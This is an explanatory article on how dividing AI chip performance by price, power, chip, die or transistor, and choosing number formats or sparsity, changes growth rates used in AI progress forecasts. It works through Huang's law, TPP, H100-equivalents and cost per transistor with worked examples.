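# How the choice of normalization in compute metrics changes AI trend forecasts

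## How hardware trends enter AI forecasts

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start from how quickly computer chips get faster, cheaper or more energy-efficient. Analysts usually express this trend as a ratio. For example, they divide each chip's speed by its price or power draw so that they can compare a small chip from 2016 with a very large one from 2025. This step is called normalization, and the quantity they divide by is the denominator. The choice of denominator can change a forecast. The same chips may improve at a steady rate per chip but at an accelerating rate per dollar, and extending those two trends into the 2030s gives different dates for the same event.

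### Chips, operations and compute

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that specializes in doing huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which companies first designed to draw images. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain that GPUs are useful for AI because the core work of an AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits easily into many small pieces. Nvidia makes the leading GPUs, while Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. In *What you need to know about AI chips*, the research group Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025.

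The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a listed peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s when it stores each number in 16 bits. Actual speeds are lower, and *Trends in machine learning hardware* (Epoch AI, 2023) gives a range of 20% to 70% of peak for AI training. Analysts use the peak anyway, because makers publish it for nearly every chip. An Epoch AI dataset of more than 180 accelerators, for instance, takes speeds from the makers' datasheets and release prices from news coverage and price archives.

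Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce an AI model (measured in FLOP, not FLOP per second). Forecasters track it because it predicts fairly well how capable the model will be. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability, to its training compute, release date and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%.

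Predicted log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so forecasts depend on how fast compute grows. If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, the predicted log-odds rise by the same amount every year. For compute to produce faster AI progress, its growth rate must increase, not just its amount. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and found that the best models improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. This is consistent with compute growth driving progress, but their method uses no information about compute, so it doesn't establish the cause.

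Hardware trends are a large part of an AI forecast, but not the only part. Mertens and colleagues found that better methods had cut the compute major developers needed for a modest fixed score by a factor of 50. The index that grew out of the benchmark work has also since begun to rise faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, while it gives a single growth rate for training compute since 2020.

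### From dollars to training compute

The best-known forecast that builds on these parts is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra first estimated how many operations it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, using the human brain and other biological comparisons as guides. Cotra then projected how many operations developers could afford each year, and looked for the year when they could afford enough. Better algorithms bring that year closer by reducing the number of operations needed. Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept this structure and added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development.

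Hardware comes in through an identity:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar

This holds by definition. All the uncertainty sits in the projections of the two factors, and "operations per dollar" needs some care, because analysts write two different quantities in nearly the same way. FLOP/s per dollar is the speed that a dollar buys: a chip's peak performance divided by its price. FLOP per dollar is the total work that a dollar buys over the time the chip stays in service. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) connects them:

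FLOP per dollar = FLOP/s per dollar × share of peak speed achieved × seconds in service

The 2023 analysis assumes that hardware runs at 35% of peak speed for two years. An H100 costs $34,000 and has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s, so a dollar buys about 29 billion FLOP/s. At 35% of peak over two years (63 million seconds), each dollar of hardware performs about 6.4 × 10^17 operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations by Astral Codex Ten's figure. On H100s, that would cost about $155,000 in hardware, excluding electricity.

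Neither assumption is firm. Leading chips from 2017 onward have gone on training frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after release, according to Epoch AI's chip overview, and putting 3.9 years into the formula in place of two would nearly double the work per dollar. It would leave the growth rate alone, provided every generation of chips gets the same treatment. The 2023 cost analysis places more trust in its growth rates than in its dollar figures for this reason. The same proviso lies behind a study of 470 GPUs in which Epoch AI compared its own 2.46-year doubling time for FLOP/s per dollar with the 2.5 years in Cotra's report, while noting that Cotra's FLOP per dollar meant total computation. If companies start to keep their chips longer, the two measures separate, and FLOP per dollar rises although no chip has improved. (A full lifetime cost per operation would also include power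 and upkeep.)

Astral Codex Ten compares the Cotra and Davidson forecasts with later data and adds a third factor to the identity, the length of the training run, which both forecasts had ignored. This factor is needed if "spending" means the purchase price of the machines, because the purchase determines only computing speed, and total compute also depends on how long the machines run. If "spending" means only the share of the machines' cost that falls on one training run, it already accounts for the run's length.

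Training compute equals training cost multiplied by operations per dollar, so the growth factors multiply in the same way. Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, which implies that operations per dollar have grown 5 / 3.5 = 1.43-fold a year. The group's direct measurement of chips sold since 2023 gives 1.49, which is close, given that the periods differ. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation therefore accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the growth in training compute, and rising budgets for the rest.

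### Growth rates, doubling times and acceleration

Analysts report the same trend as a percentage, a yearly multiple, a doubling time or a number of orders of magnitude (tenfold steps, or OOMs) per year. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles after T years, where (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Growth of 49% a year means a doubling time of 1.7 years, and growth of 60% means 1.5 years. Converting between growth rates and doubling times is a useful check on published numbers. Epoch AI's overview puts the gain in energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year and, in the same sentence, at a doubling every 2.7 years. But growth of 40% a year means a doubling time of 2.1 years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. After a decade, forecasts based on the two published figures would differ by more than a factor of two.

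Researchers use a log-linear fit to estimate a single growth rate from many chips. They take the natural logarithm of each value, plot it against time and draw the straight line closest to the points. Del Sozzo and colleagues do this for 102 Nvidia chips. If the line's slope is b per year, the annual growth rate is e^b − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / b years.

Take five yearly values of some measure of performance: 10, 11, 12.1, 24.2 and 48.4. Their natural logarithms are 2.303, 2.398, 2.493, 3.186 and 3.879. Count the years from the middle one, as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The slope of the best line is then the sum of each year number times its logarithm, divided by the sum of the squared year numbers:

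b = (−2 × 2.303 − 2.398 + 3.186 + 2 × 3.879) / 10 = 0.394

The series grew 10% a year and then 100% a year. The fit averaged the two rates to 48% a year, a rate that did not occur in any year.

Epoch AI estimated growth of 49% a year by fitting a line to the average performance per dollar of AI chips sold in the twelve quarters from 2023 through 2025. Growth was about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then rose to roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. The estimate's 90% confidence interval, from 36% to 66%, contains neither of those rates. The interval measures uncertainty about the average slope, so it doesn't show that the slope changed.

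In the study of trends, acceleration means a rise in the percentage growth rate. On an ordinary chart, any steady exponential curve gets steeper, so a steepening curve does not by itself show acceleration. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances represent equal multiples, steady exponential growth is a straight line and acceleration is an upward bend. The size of the bend is the logarithmic growth rate after the change minus the rate before it.

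### What division does to a trend

Now divide one growing quantity by another. If performance multiplies by 1 + p in a year and price by 1 + q, performance per dollar multiplies by

(1 + p) / (1 + q)

Over any period, a ratio's growth factor is the numerator's growth factor divided by the denominator's. For example, in Epoch AI's inflation-adjusted figures, Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the company's 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the price. Dividing 200 by 5.5 gives about 36 times the performance per dollar (Epoch AI's unrounded figure is 37).

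Subtracting the percentage growth in price from that in performance gives an inaccurate growth rate for performance per dollar at the speeds common in computing. If performance grows 60% and price 15%, subtraction gives 45%, but the correct figure is 39% (1.60 / 1.15 = 1.39). Subtraction is exact only for logarithms. Supply Side Liberal's *The Logarithmic Harmony of Percent Changes and Growth Rates* illustrates the problem with ordinary percentages: a number raised by 50% and then lowered by 50% ends at 75% of its original value. Equal rises and falls in the logarithm cancel.

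The quotient rule also holds for fitted trends, as long as each trend is fitted to the same chips on the same dates. For the fastest Nvidia chip of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed grew 68.7% a year and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, grew 29.6%. Dividing 1.687 by 1.296 gives 30.2% annual growth in speed per unit of bandwidth, which matches their separate fit of that ratio. The rule is less exact when data are missing. Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69) and longer training (1.53). The product of these factors is 3.6, compared with 4.2 for training compute measured directly. The two figures differ because different AI models were missing different pieces of information.

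For bends the rule is simpler still. The logarithm of a ratio is the logarithm of the top minus the logarithm of the bottom, at every date, so the changes in slope subtract as well:

bend of the ratio = bend of the top − bend of the bottom

A ratio's growth rate can therefore change even when its numerator grows at a constant rate. For example, if performance grew 60% every year while chip prices rose 15% a year for two years and then stopped rising, performance per dollar would grow faster after the second year.

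| Year | Performance | Price | Performance per dollar | Growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 160 | 115 | 1.39 | 39% |
| 2 | 256 | 132 | 1.94 | 39% |
| 3 | 410 | 132 | 3.10 | 60% |
| 4 | 655 | 132 | 4.96 | 60% |

After year 2, the doubling time of the per-dollar series falls from 2.1 years to 1.5, although performance keeps growing at the same rate as before. The acceleration comes entirely from price. The slope of log price decreases by 0.14, so the slope of log performance per dollar increases by 0.14.

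How much this matters to a forecast depends on what else is growing. Suppose a milestone needs a million times today's training compute and budgets double every year. If compute per dollar grows 39% a year, the milestone is 13.5 years away, and at 60% it is 11.9 years away. With flat budgets, the wait is 42 years at 39% and 29 years at 60%. A forecast that assumes spending will level off therefore depends more on the hardware trend, and on whether the price freeze will last.

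Dividing performance by price can also hide an acceleration. Suppose performance growth rises from 40% to 60% a year just as prices, previously flat, start rising 14.3% a year. Performance per dollar grows 40% a year both before the change (1.40 / 1.00) and after it (1.60 / 1.143), so the per-dollar trend doesn't show that engineering progress sped up. A buyer with a fixed budget has gained nothing from the speedup so far. Whether the buyer gains later depends on why prices rose. If the seller took a larger profit, competition could still bring prices down.

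A change in a ratio's trend can come from the numerator, the denominator or both, and a steady trend can hide changes in both that offset each other. Plotting the two separately before extrapolating makes these changes visible. The right denominator depends on the question. A company with a fixed budget needs performance per dollar. A data center operator whose grid connection is already at its limit needs performance per watt, however much money it has. Someone who wants to know whether progress in chip design itself is speeding up should leave prices out of the calculation.

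| Question | Divide performance by | What can bend the trend when engineering has not changed pace |
|---|---|---|
| How much computation does a budget buy? | Dollars | Sellers change their prices |
| How much computation can a power supply run? | Watts | Makers change the safety margins in their power ratings |
| How fast does engineering improve? | A unit of hardware, such as a chip or a transistor | Makers put more silicon into each "chip" |

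## What counts as performance

A chip's speed depends on the kind of arithmetic it is doing, so the numerator of the ratio needs as much care as the denominator. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's H100 at 67 trillion FLOP/s for one kind of arithmetic and 990 trillion for another. An analyst who switches to a faster kind partway through a series of chips gets a higher growth rate than one who follows the same kind throughout, even though every speed in both series is correct.

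### Number formats, tensor cores and sparsity

A number format sets how many bits (binary digits) a chip uses to store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits and FP16 uses 16, and the newest chips also offer FP8 and FP4. Using fewer bits reduces the precision or range of values but allows smaller circuits. According to Epoch AI's 2023 hardware report, an FP32 multiplier takes up roughly five times the area of an FP16 multiplier. Numbers with fewer bits also need less memory and less time to move around the chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the rule of thumb that halving the bits doubles the listed speed.

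Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small matrices (tables of numbers) in a single operation. Nvidia introduced them in 2017 with the V100. Each V100 tensor core multiplies two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit (FP16) numbers and adds a third matrix to the result in one clock cycle. This takes 64 multiplications, each with an addition, while an ordinary core does one of each per cycle. Tensor cores can do little else, but matrix multiplication is most of the computation AI models need. The V100's 16-bit speed is 31 TFLOP/s on its ordinary cores and about 120 on its tensor cores. For the H100, the figures are 130 and 990.

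Structured sparsity doubles the listed speed again. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros when at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. The doubled figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip never performs, and a developer benefits only if the model's numbers fit the pattern. Speeds listed without this feature are called dense. Older chips lacked the feature, so counting it raises Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate of annual growth in 16-bit speed from 62% to 73%.

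These are all peak speeds. Nvidia calculates them from the boost clock, the chip's fastest setting, which it can hold only until it overheats and slows down.

### Taking Huang's law apart

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the observation that GPU performance on AI work improves much faster than would be suggested by Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Nvidia's 2024 chart of Huang's law runs from 19 TFLOP/s for the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 TFLOP/s for the B200 in 2024, an increase of about 1,050-fold in eight years, or 138% a year.

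The P100's figure is for FP16, while the B200's is for FP4 with sparsity. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four, and sparsity for a factor of two:

1,050 / (4 × 2) ≈ 132

An increase of 132-fold in eight years is 84% a year. Epoch AI's chip table offers a check on this. It has a dense 16-bit speed of 2,500 TFLOP/s for each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system, which uses the same chip, and 2,500 / 19 is also 132. (The B200 on its own runs a little slower, at 2,200.)

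Even the 84% includes a one-time jump. The P100 had no tensor cores, and the V100, released a year later, was six times as fast when using them. From the V100 to the GB200, dense 16-bit speed rose 21-fold in seven years, or 54% a year. Part of that increase came from joining two pieces of silicon and counting them as one chip.

The result is similar for an earlier version of the law. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* describes a 1,000-fold increase over a decade in the speed of inference (running a trained model) on a single GPU. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally attributed a factor of 16 to better number formats, the largest single gain (report reprinted by StatNano, 2023). Without that factor, the increase is about 62-fold, and the growth rate falls from 100% to 51% a year.

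Figures like these are easily repeated without their units. Tom's Hardware's *In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times* quotes a later remark by Huang and notes that he never explained what had grown a million-fold. It also puts the B200 at 20,000 times the P100's performance, but the speeds it gives for the two chips differ by a factor of about 1,050.

Forecasts can't extrapolate the gain from narrower number formats indefinitely, because each number needs at least one bit. Nvidia went from 16 bits to 4 in eight years, and another eight years at that pace would reach one bit. Sparsity has a similar limit, since doubling the speed again would require three of every four numbers to be zero.

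On a logarithmic chart, narrower formats contributed 0.17 a year to the slope of Huang's law, and sparsity contributed 0.09. If both gains stop and other improvements continue at the same pace, growth drops from 138% to 84% a year. Over ten years, forecasts at those two rates differ by a factor of 13. Always plotting each chip's fastest format can also create an acceleration, because the line bends upward whenever Nvidia adds a narrower format.

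### How much useful work narrow formats do

Dividing the B200's 4-bit speed by four treats a 4-bit operation as worth a quarter of a 16-bit one. This understates the chip's performance if a developer can train an equally good model with 4-bit numbers.

In late 2025 it was unclear whether developers would use the low-precision features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200). *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, found no evidence that anyone had yet done so at scale. However, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) had already described a promising experiment, in which a model with 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, mostly in Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed close to that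 of an 8-bit version, with a small gap late in training.

Larger runs followed in 2026. At three points in the 4-bit training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large model, Nvidia made a copy and trained it in 16 bits for another 74 billion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several training recipes on two smaller models over a trillion tokens. With the best recipe, the final loss was less than 0.81% higher than with 16-bit training for one model and less than 1.2% higher for the other.

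Those runs were not entirely 4-bit, though. Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15% of each network's layers in 16 bits. When they put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. The exception costs a surprising amount of speed. Suppose that every layer needs the same amount of arithmetic and that 4-bit operations run four times as fast. The time needed, relative to 16-bit training, is then

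0.85 / 4 + 0.15 = 0.36

which makes training 2.8 times as fast, not four times.

Inference also works well in narrow formats. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of one model. Both solved 52.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the score fell from 76.5% at 16 bits to 75.4% at 4 bits. The largest drop was from 24.4% to 22.1%, on a test of command-line tasks, and a few scores rose.

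Below four bits the case weakens. *QuEST* (2025) uses a formula for a model's loss L in which narrower formats act as if they shrank the model:

L = A × (N × eff(P))^−α + B × D^−β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data, and eff(P) is the fraction of the parameters' value that remains at P bits. A narrower format is worth using if it raises speed by a larger factor than it lowers eff(P). By this test, 4 bits was slightly better than 3 and clearly better than every wider format, although training remained stable down to one bit. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) puts the best trade-off at 4 to 8 bits.

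The result depends on how much speed increases with each bit dropped. *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that going below 4 bits doesn't help if speed rises in proportion, as on current hardware, but that 2 bits would still help if speed rose with the square. *ParetoQ* (2025) finds that among models that take up equal memory, 2-bit and 3-bit versions often beat 4-bit ones, while 1-bit versions lose a lot of accuracy. This doesn't directly contradict the other results, because memory is a different constraint from computing speed.

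A forecaster can therefore count much of the gain from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic as real for developers who use 4-bit arithmetic. If 2-bit arithmetic also becomes practical, it will double performance again, equal to a little over a year of growth at 84% per year.

### Total Processing Performance and H100-equivalents

Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a way to compare chips without giving credit for narrower formats. It multiplies speed by the number of bits:

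TPP = peak dense operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

The H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. Its TPP is the same at both precisions (990 × 16 = 1,980 × 8 = 15,840) because halving the bits doubles the speed. The US government uses TPP in its export rules for chips and counts only dense speeds, which also excludes the gain from sparsity. The P100 has a TPP of 304 and each GPU in a GB200 has 40,000, so TPP gives the 132-fold increase directly.

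TPP doesn't remove the gain from tensor cores. The H100's ordinary cores have a TPP of only 2,144 in FP32 (67 × 32), about a seventh of the chip's full TPP. Multiplying by bit length also fails to cancel the gain from lower precision when a maker favors one format. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's B300, from 2025, performs 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits but 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, about three times as many. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits, and the export rules use the higher value. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis puts the B300's dense 4-bit speed more than 50% above the B200's, while Epoch AI's 16-bit figures for the two chips differ by only 14%.

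Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 through 2025 uses TPP, so it excludes buyers' gains from narrower formats. A buyer who moved steadily from 8-bit to 4-bit work over that period would have doubled their operations per dollar on top of that trend. Doubling over three years is growth of 26% a year, which brings the combined rate to 88% a year (1.49 × 1.26 ≈ 1.88). Both rates are correct, but only the 49% rate could continue after the buyer has fully moved to 4-bit work.

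Analysts who add up many kinds of chips often use a different unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit captures changes that a count of chips would miss. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's chips by its partner Broadcom rose about 65% in number in the third quarter of 2026 but doubled in H100-equivalents.

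Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes that the major labs now use 8-bit formats widely for both training and inference. It adds that another format would give the same ratios in most cases, since speed usually rises as the number of bits falls. Blackwell is an important exception, because the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, a B300, which is a Blackwell chip, equals 4,500 / 1,980 = 2.3 H100s. If the B300 runs at 4 bits and the H100 at 8, it equals 14,000 / 1,980 = 7.1 H100s.

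The choice of numerical precision can more than double an estimate. Assuming no exports and no smuggling, the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would get 21 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if measured using Blackwell's 8-bit speed, and 49 times as much using its 4-bit speed.

H100-equivalents are still based on peak speed, and achieved speed can grow at a different rate. Inference speed often depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips than on how fast it can calculate. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for these factors. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

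Operators can also get more out of a chip after buying it. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia design that runs the memory-heavy and calculation-heavy parts of inference on separate groups of GPUs. This puts more of each chip's capacity to use without changing its peak speed. The gain is also limited, since hardware that runs at 35% of its peak can improve less than threefold this way.

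### Whether tensor and ordinary cores belong in one trend

Researchers who agree on the number format can still disagree about which circuits to count. Del Sozzo and colleagues, at the research group MIT FutureTech, use a chip's tensor cores if it has them and its ordinary cores if it doesn't, and fit one line through all the chips. Epoch AI keeps the two kinds of core in separate series. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware*, Epoch AI's Rahman (2024) found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, compared with MIT FutureTech's figure of 62%.

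| Format | Speed per year, MIT | Speed per year, Epoch AI | Speed per dollar per year, MIT | Speed per dollar per year, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, dense | 62% | 36% | 41% | 30% |
| FP16, with sparsity | 73% | – | 50% | – |
| FP32, dense | 51% | 28% | 31% | 30% |
| FP32, with sparsity | 61% | – | 40% | – |

Forecasts based on the two dense FP16 rates differ almost sixfold after ten years. The difference is a little over twofold per dollar, and for FP32 per dollar the two groups are nearly the same.

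Del Sozzo and colleagues defend pooling because the two kinds of core compete for space on the chip. Nvidia can cut one to make room for more of the other, as it did in the B300 by giving up much of the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific computing relies on. A series that covers only ordinary cores would show a decline, even if the chip got better at AI. They also object to Epoch AI's sample of about 170 devices from many makers because it gives rarely used chips as much weight as the Nvidia models that dominate the market.

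Epoch AI separated them because tensor cores are more specialized, so their speeds measure something different. In 2023 it also had too little data to do much else, with 16-bit tensor speeds for only eight chips. It therefore reported a steady trend of doubling every 2.3 years and, separately, an eight- to tenfold jump for moving from ordinary FP32 to tensor FP16. An eightfold jump equals about seven years of the steady trend. Epoch AI's table now has 16-bit tensor speeds for more than 50 chips.

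Epoch AI's trend for ordinary FP16 performance also includes at least some tensor speeds. The ordinary series lists the H100 at 130 TFLOP/s and the B200, released 18 months later, at 2,200. Ordinary cores did not get 17 times faster in that time, and the B200's figure is the same as its entry in the tensor series.

Much of the disagreement may come down to how a fitted line handles a jump. If chips are spread evenly over a period and speed jumps once, halfway through, the jump adds 1.5 times its logarithm, divided by the length of the period, to the slope. The MIT data cover 18 years, and tensor cores arrived near the middle. Take Epoch AI's 36% a year and add one eightfold jump:

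ln 1.36 + 1.5 × ln 8 / 18 = 0.307 + 0.173 = 0.481

A slope of 0.481 means growth of 62% a year, the same as MIT's rate. The match is this close partly by luck, since the two groups studied different chips. But it shows that steady growth of 36% a year with a single jump can look like 62% in a pooled fit. The jump here includes a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, because Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds for chips from before 2016, which had no hardware for FP16.

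Pooling makes sense for measuring how much faster AI hardware became between 2007 and 2025, because AI developers did switch to tensor cores. But a forecast needs the growth rate after the switch. Growth of 54% a year between the V100 and the GB200 suggests that 36% is too low for Nvidia's leading chips and 62% is somewhat too high, although comparing two chips gives much weaker evidence than fitting a trend.

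## Per chip, per transistor and per unit of chip area

The growth rate of 54% a year between the V100 and the GB200 depends on what counts as one chip. The V100 contains one piece of silicon, while each GPU in a GB200 contains two. Over those seven years, speed rose 21-fold per GPU but about 10-fold per piece of silicon, and the latter is a growth rate of 40% a year. Over ten years, forecasts at the two rates differ by a factor of 2.7.

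### Dies, packages and boards

Chip factories print many copies of a circuit onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut it into pieces called dies. A package houses one or more dies, often with memory beside them, and a circuit board carries one or more packages. People use "chip" and "GPU" to mean the die, the package or the board.

The distinction matters more now because Nvidia's dies have reached the largest area that circuit-printing machines can expose at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Nvidia therefore built each Blackwell GPU from two dies. At 16-bit precision, the two-die B200 is 122% faster than the one-die H100 per package but only 11% faster per die.

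Nvidia's K80, from 2014, has two dies on one board, which exchange data through a relatively slow switch. The dies in Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 share a package and a much faster link, so software can use them as one processor. This difference is a reason to count a K80 as two GPUs and a B200 as one, but Del Sozzo and colleagues count each product as one GPU. Epoch AI's speed for the B200 also covers both dies. Doubling a product's figure by counting both dies makes a fitted trend steeper if the product came out near the end of the period and flatter if it came out near the start.

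Nvidia has also changed how it counts GPUs. It named its Blackwell rack NVL72, after the 72 packages inside. In 2025, Jensen Huang announced that Nvidia would count dies instead when naming the next rack, Rubin. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap*, the Rubin rack became "NVL144" although the amount of silicon had barely changed. Nvidia later went back to counting packages and renamed the rack NVL72. Anyone who had divided the rack's speed by 144 to get the speed of each Rubin GPU would have gotten half the figure that the package count gives.

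"GB200" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either a single GPU or a module with two GPUs and a CPU. A report that a company has bought 100,000 GB200s could mean 100,000 or 200,000 GPUs. A forecaster who estimates computing capacity from such reports has to find out which meaning applies.

### Moore's law and operations per transistor

Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits. Moore's law, in its common form, concerns only how many of them fit on a chip. It makes no prediction about speed, which also depends on what the transistors do:

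performance per chip = operations per second per transistor × transistors per chip

Nvidia's specifications give the transistor counts for five generations:

| Chip | Year | Transistors (billions) | Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Operations per second per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 | 19 | 1,240 |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 | 120 | 5,690 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 312 | 5,760 |
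| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 990 | 12,400 |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 | 2,200 | 10,600 |

From the P100 to the B200, transistors rose 14-fold and speed 116-fold, so operations per transistor rose 8.5-fold. Moore's law predicts a 16-fold rise in transistors over those eight years. The B200 comes close if it counts as one chip, with a doubling time of 2.1 years. But it consists of two dies, and transistors per die rose only 6.8-fold, a doubling every 2.9 years.

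More than half of the growth in operations per transistor (on a logarithmic scale) came in one year, when the V100 introduced tensor cores. In the seven years since, the figure has risen 1.9-fold, or 9% a year. It fell by 15% between the H100 and the B200. At 16 bits, the B200 is faster than the H100 only because it has 2.6 times as many transistors.

This comparison leaves out Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic. Operations per transistor rise by about 70% when a buyer moves from 8-bit work on an H100 to 4-bit work on a B200. A chipmaker can also raise the figure by cutting other functions, as Nvidia did with 64-bit arithmetic on the B300, but only until there are no more functions to cut.

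Transistor counts also include circuits that nobody can use. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the full Hopper die has 18,432 ordinary 32-bit cores, but the products Nvidia makes from it have 16,896 or 14,592. Large dies nearly always have some defects, so Nvidia includes spare cores and switches off the faulty ones, which lets it sell dies it would otherwise scrap. One product can therefore have 16% more working cores than another with the same transistor count.

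For a forecast of how much computation a budget will buy, the useful version of the identity has dollars in it:

performance per dollar = operations per second per transistor × transistors per dollar

In Epoch AI's comparison, the GB300 has roughly 200 times the TPP of the P100 at 5.5 times the price. Each GPU in a GB300 has 208 billion transistors, the same as the B200 and 13.6 times as many as the P100. Operations per transistor, with credit for bit width, therefore rose about 15-fold, and transistors per dollar rose 2.5-fold (13.6 / 5.5). On a logarithmic scale, three quarters of the growth in performance per dollar came from the increase in operations per transistor.

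### Cost per transistor since 28 nanometers

Moore's original observation was partly about cost. He wrote in 1965 that the "complexity for minimum component costs" was doubling every year (quoted in a 2014 post on Design & Reuse). That complexity is the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. For decades, the number of transistors per chip rose while the cost of each transistor fell, so it was easy to treat the two as one trend.

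The cost of a transistor equals the cost of processing a square millimeter of silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. Each new manufacturing generation traditionally shrank a circuit's dimensions by 30%, which halved its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and doubled the number of transistors per square millimeter. If processing that square millimeter cost 40% more, each transistor cost 1.4 / 2 = 0.7 times as much as before. If processing costs twice as much, the cost per transistor stays the same.

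Zvi Or-Bach, chief executive of the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that cost per transistor had already stopped falling with the 28-nanometer generation, which went into mass production around 2012. Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* supports this with a forecast from the consultancy IBS that the cost of a logic gate (a small group of transistors) would rise with each generation of FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that came next. It also notes that Samsung presented 28 nanometers as the generation with the lowest cost per transistor.

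These sources were not neutral. Or-Bach's company works on stacking circuits, an alternative to shrinking them, and IBS's table appeared at an event for FD-SOI, a rival to FinFETs. A later statement from Google, which designs its own AI chips, carries more weight. According to Semiconductor Digest, Google's Milind Shah said at a 2023 engineering conference that the traditional 0.7-fold reduction in cost per transistor had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes a rise since 2012 in the same data, while PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* describes costs for the newest generations as only slightly higher than for older ones. PC Gamer also doubts the claim.

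However, a conference analysis described on the blog of Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, found that cost per transistor kept improving for products that sell 100 million units. The curve was much flatter at 300,000 units. The difference comes from fixed costs, such as designing the chip and making the masks (the stencils for printing it), which are spread over every unit sold. No single AI chip comes near 100 million units, since all designs together had reached only about 20 million by late 2025. But AI chips are very large and sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so fixed costs can be a small share of the price. For example, a fixed cost of $500 million spread over two million GPUs would add $250 to each.

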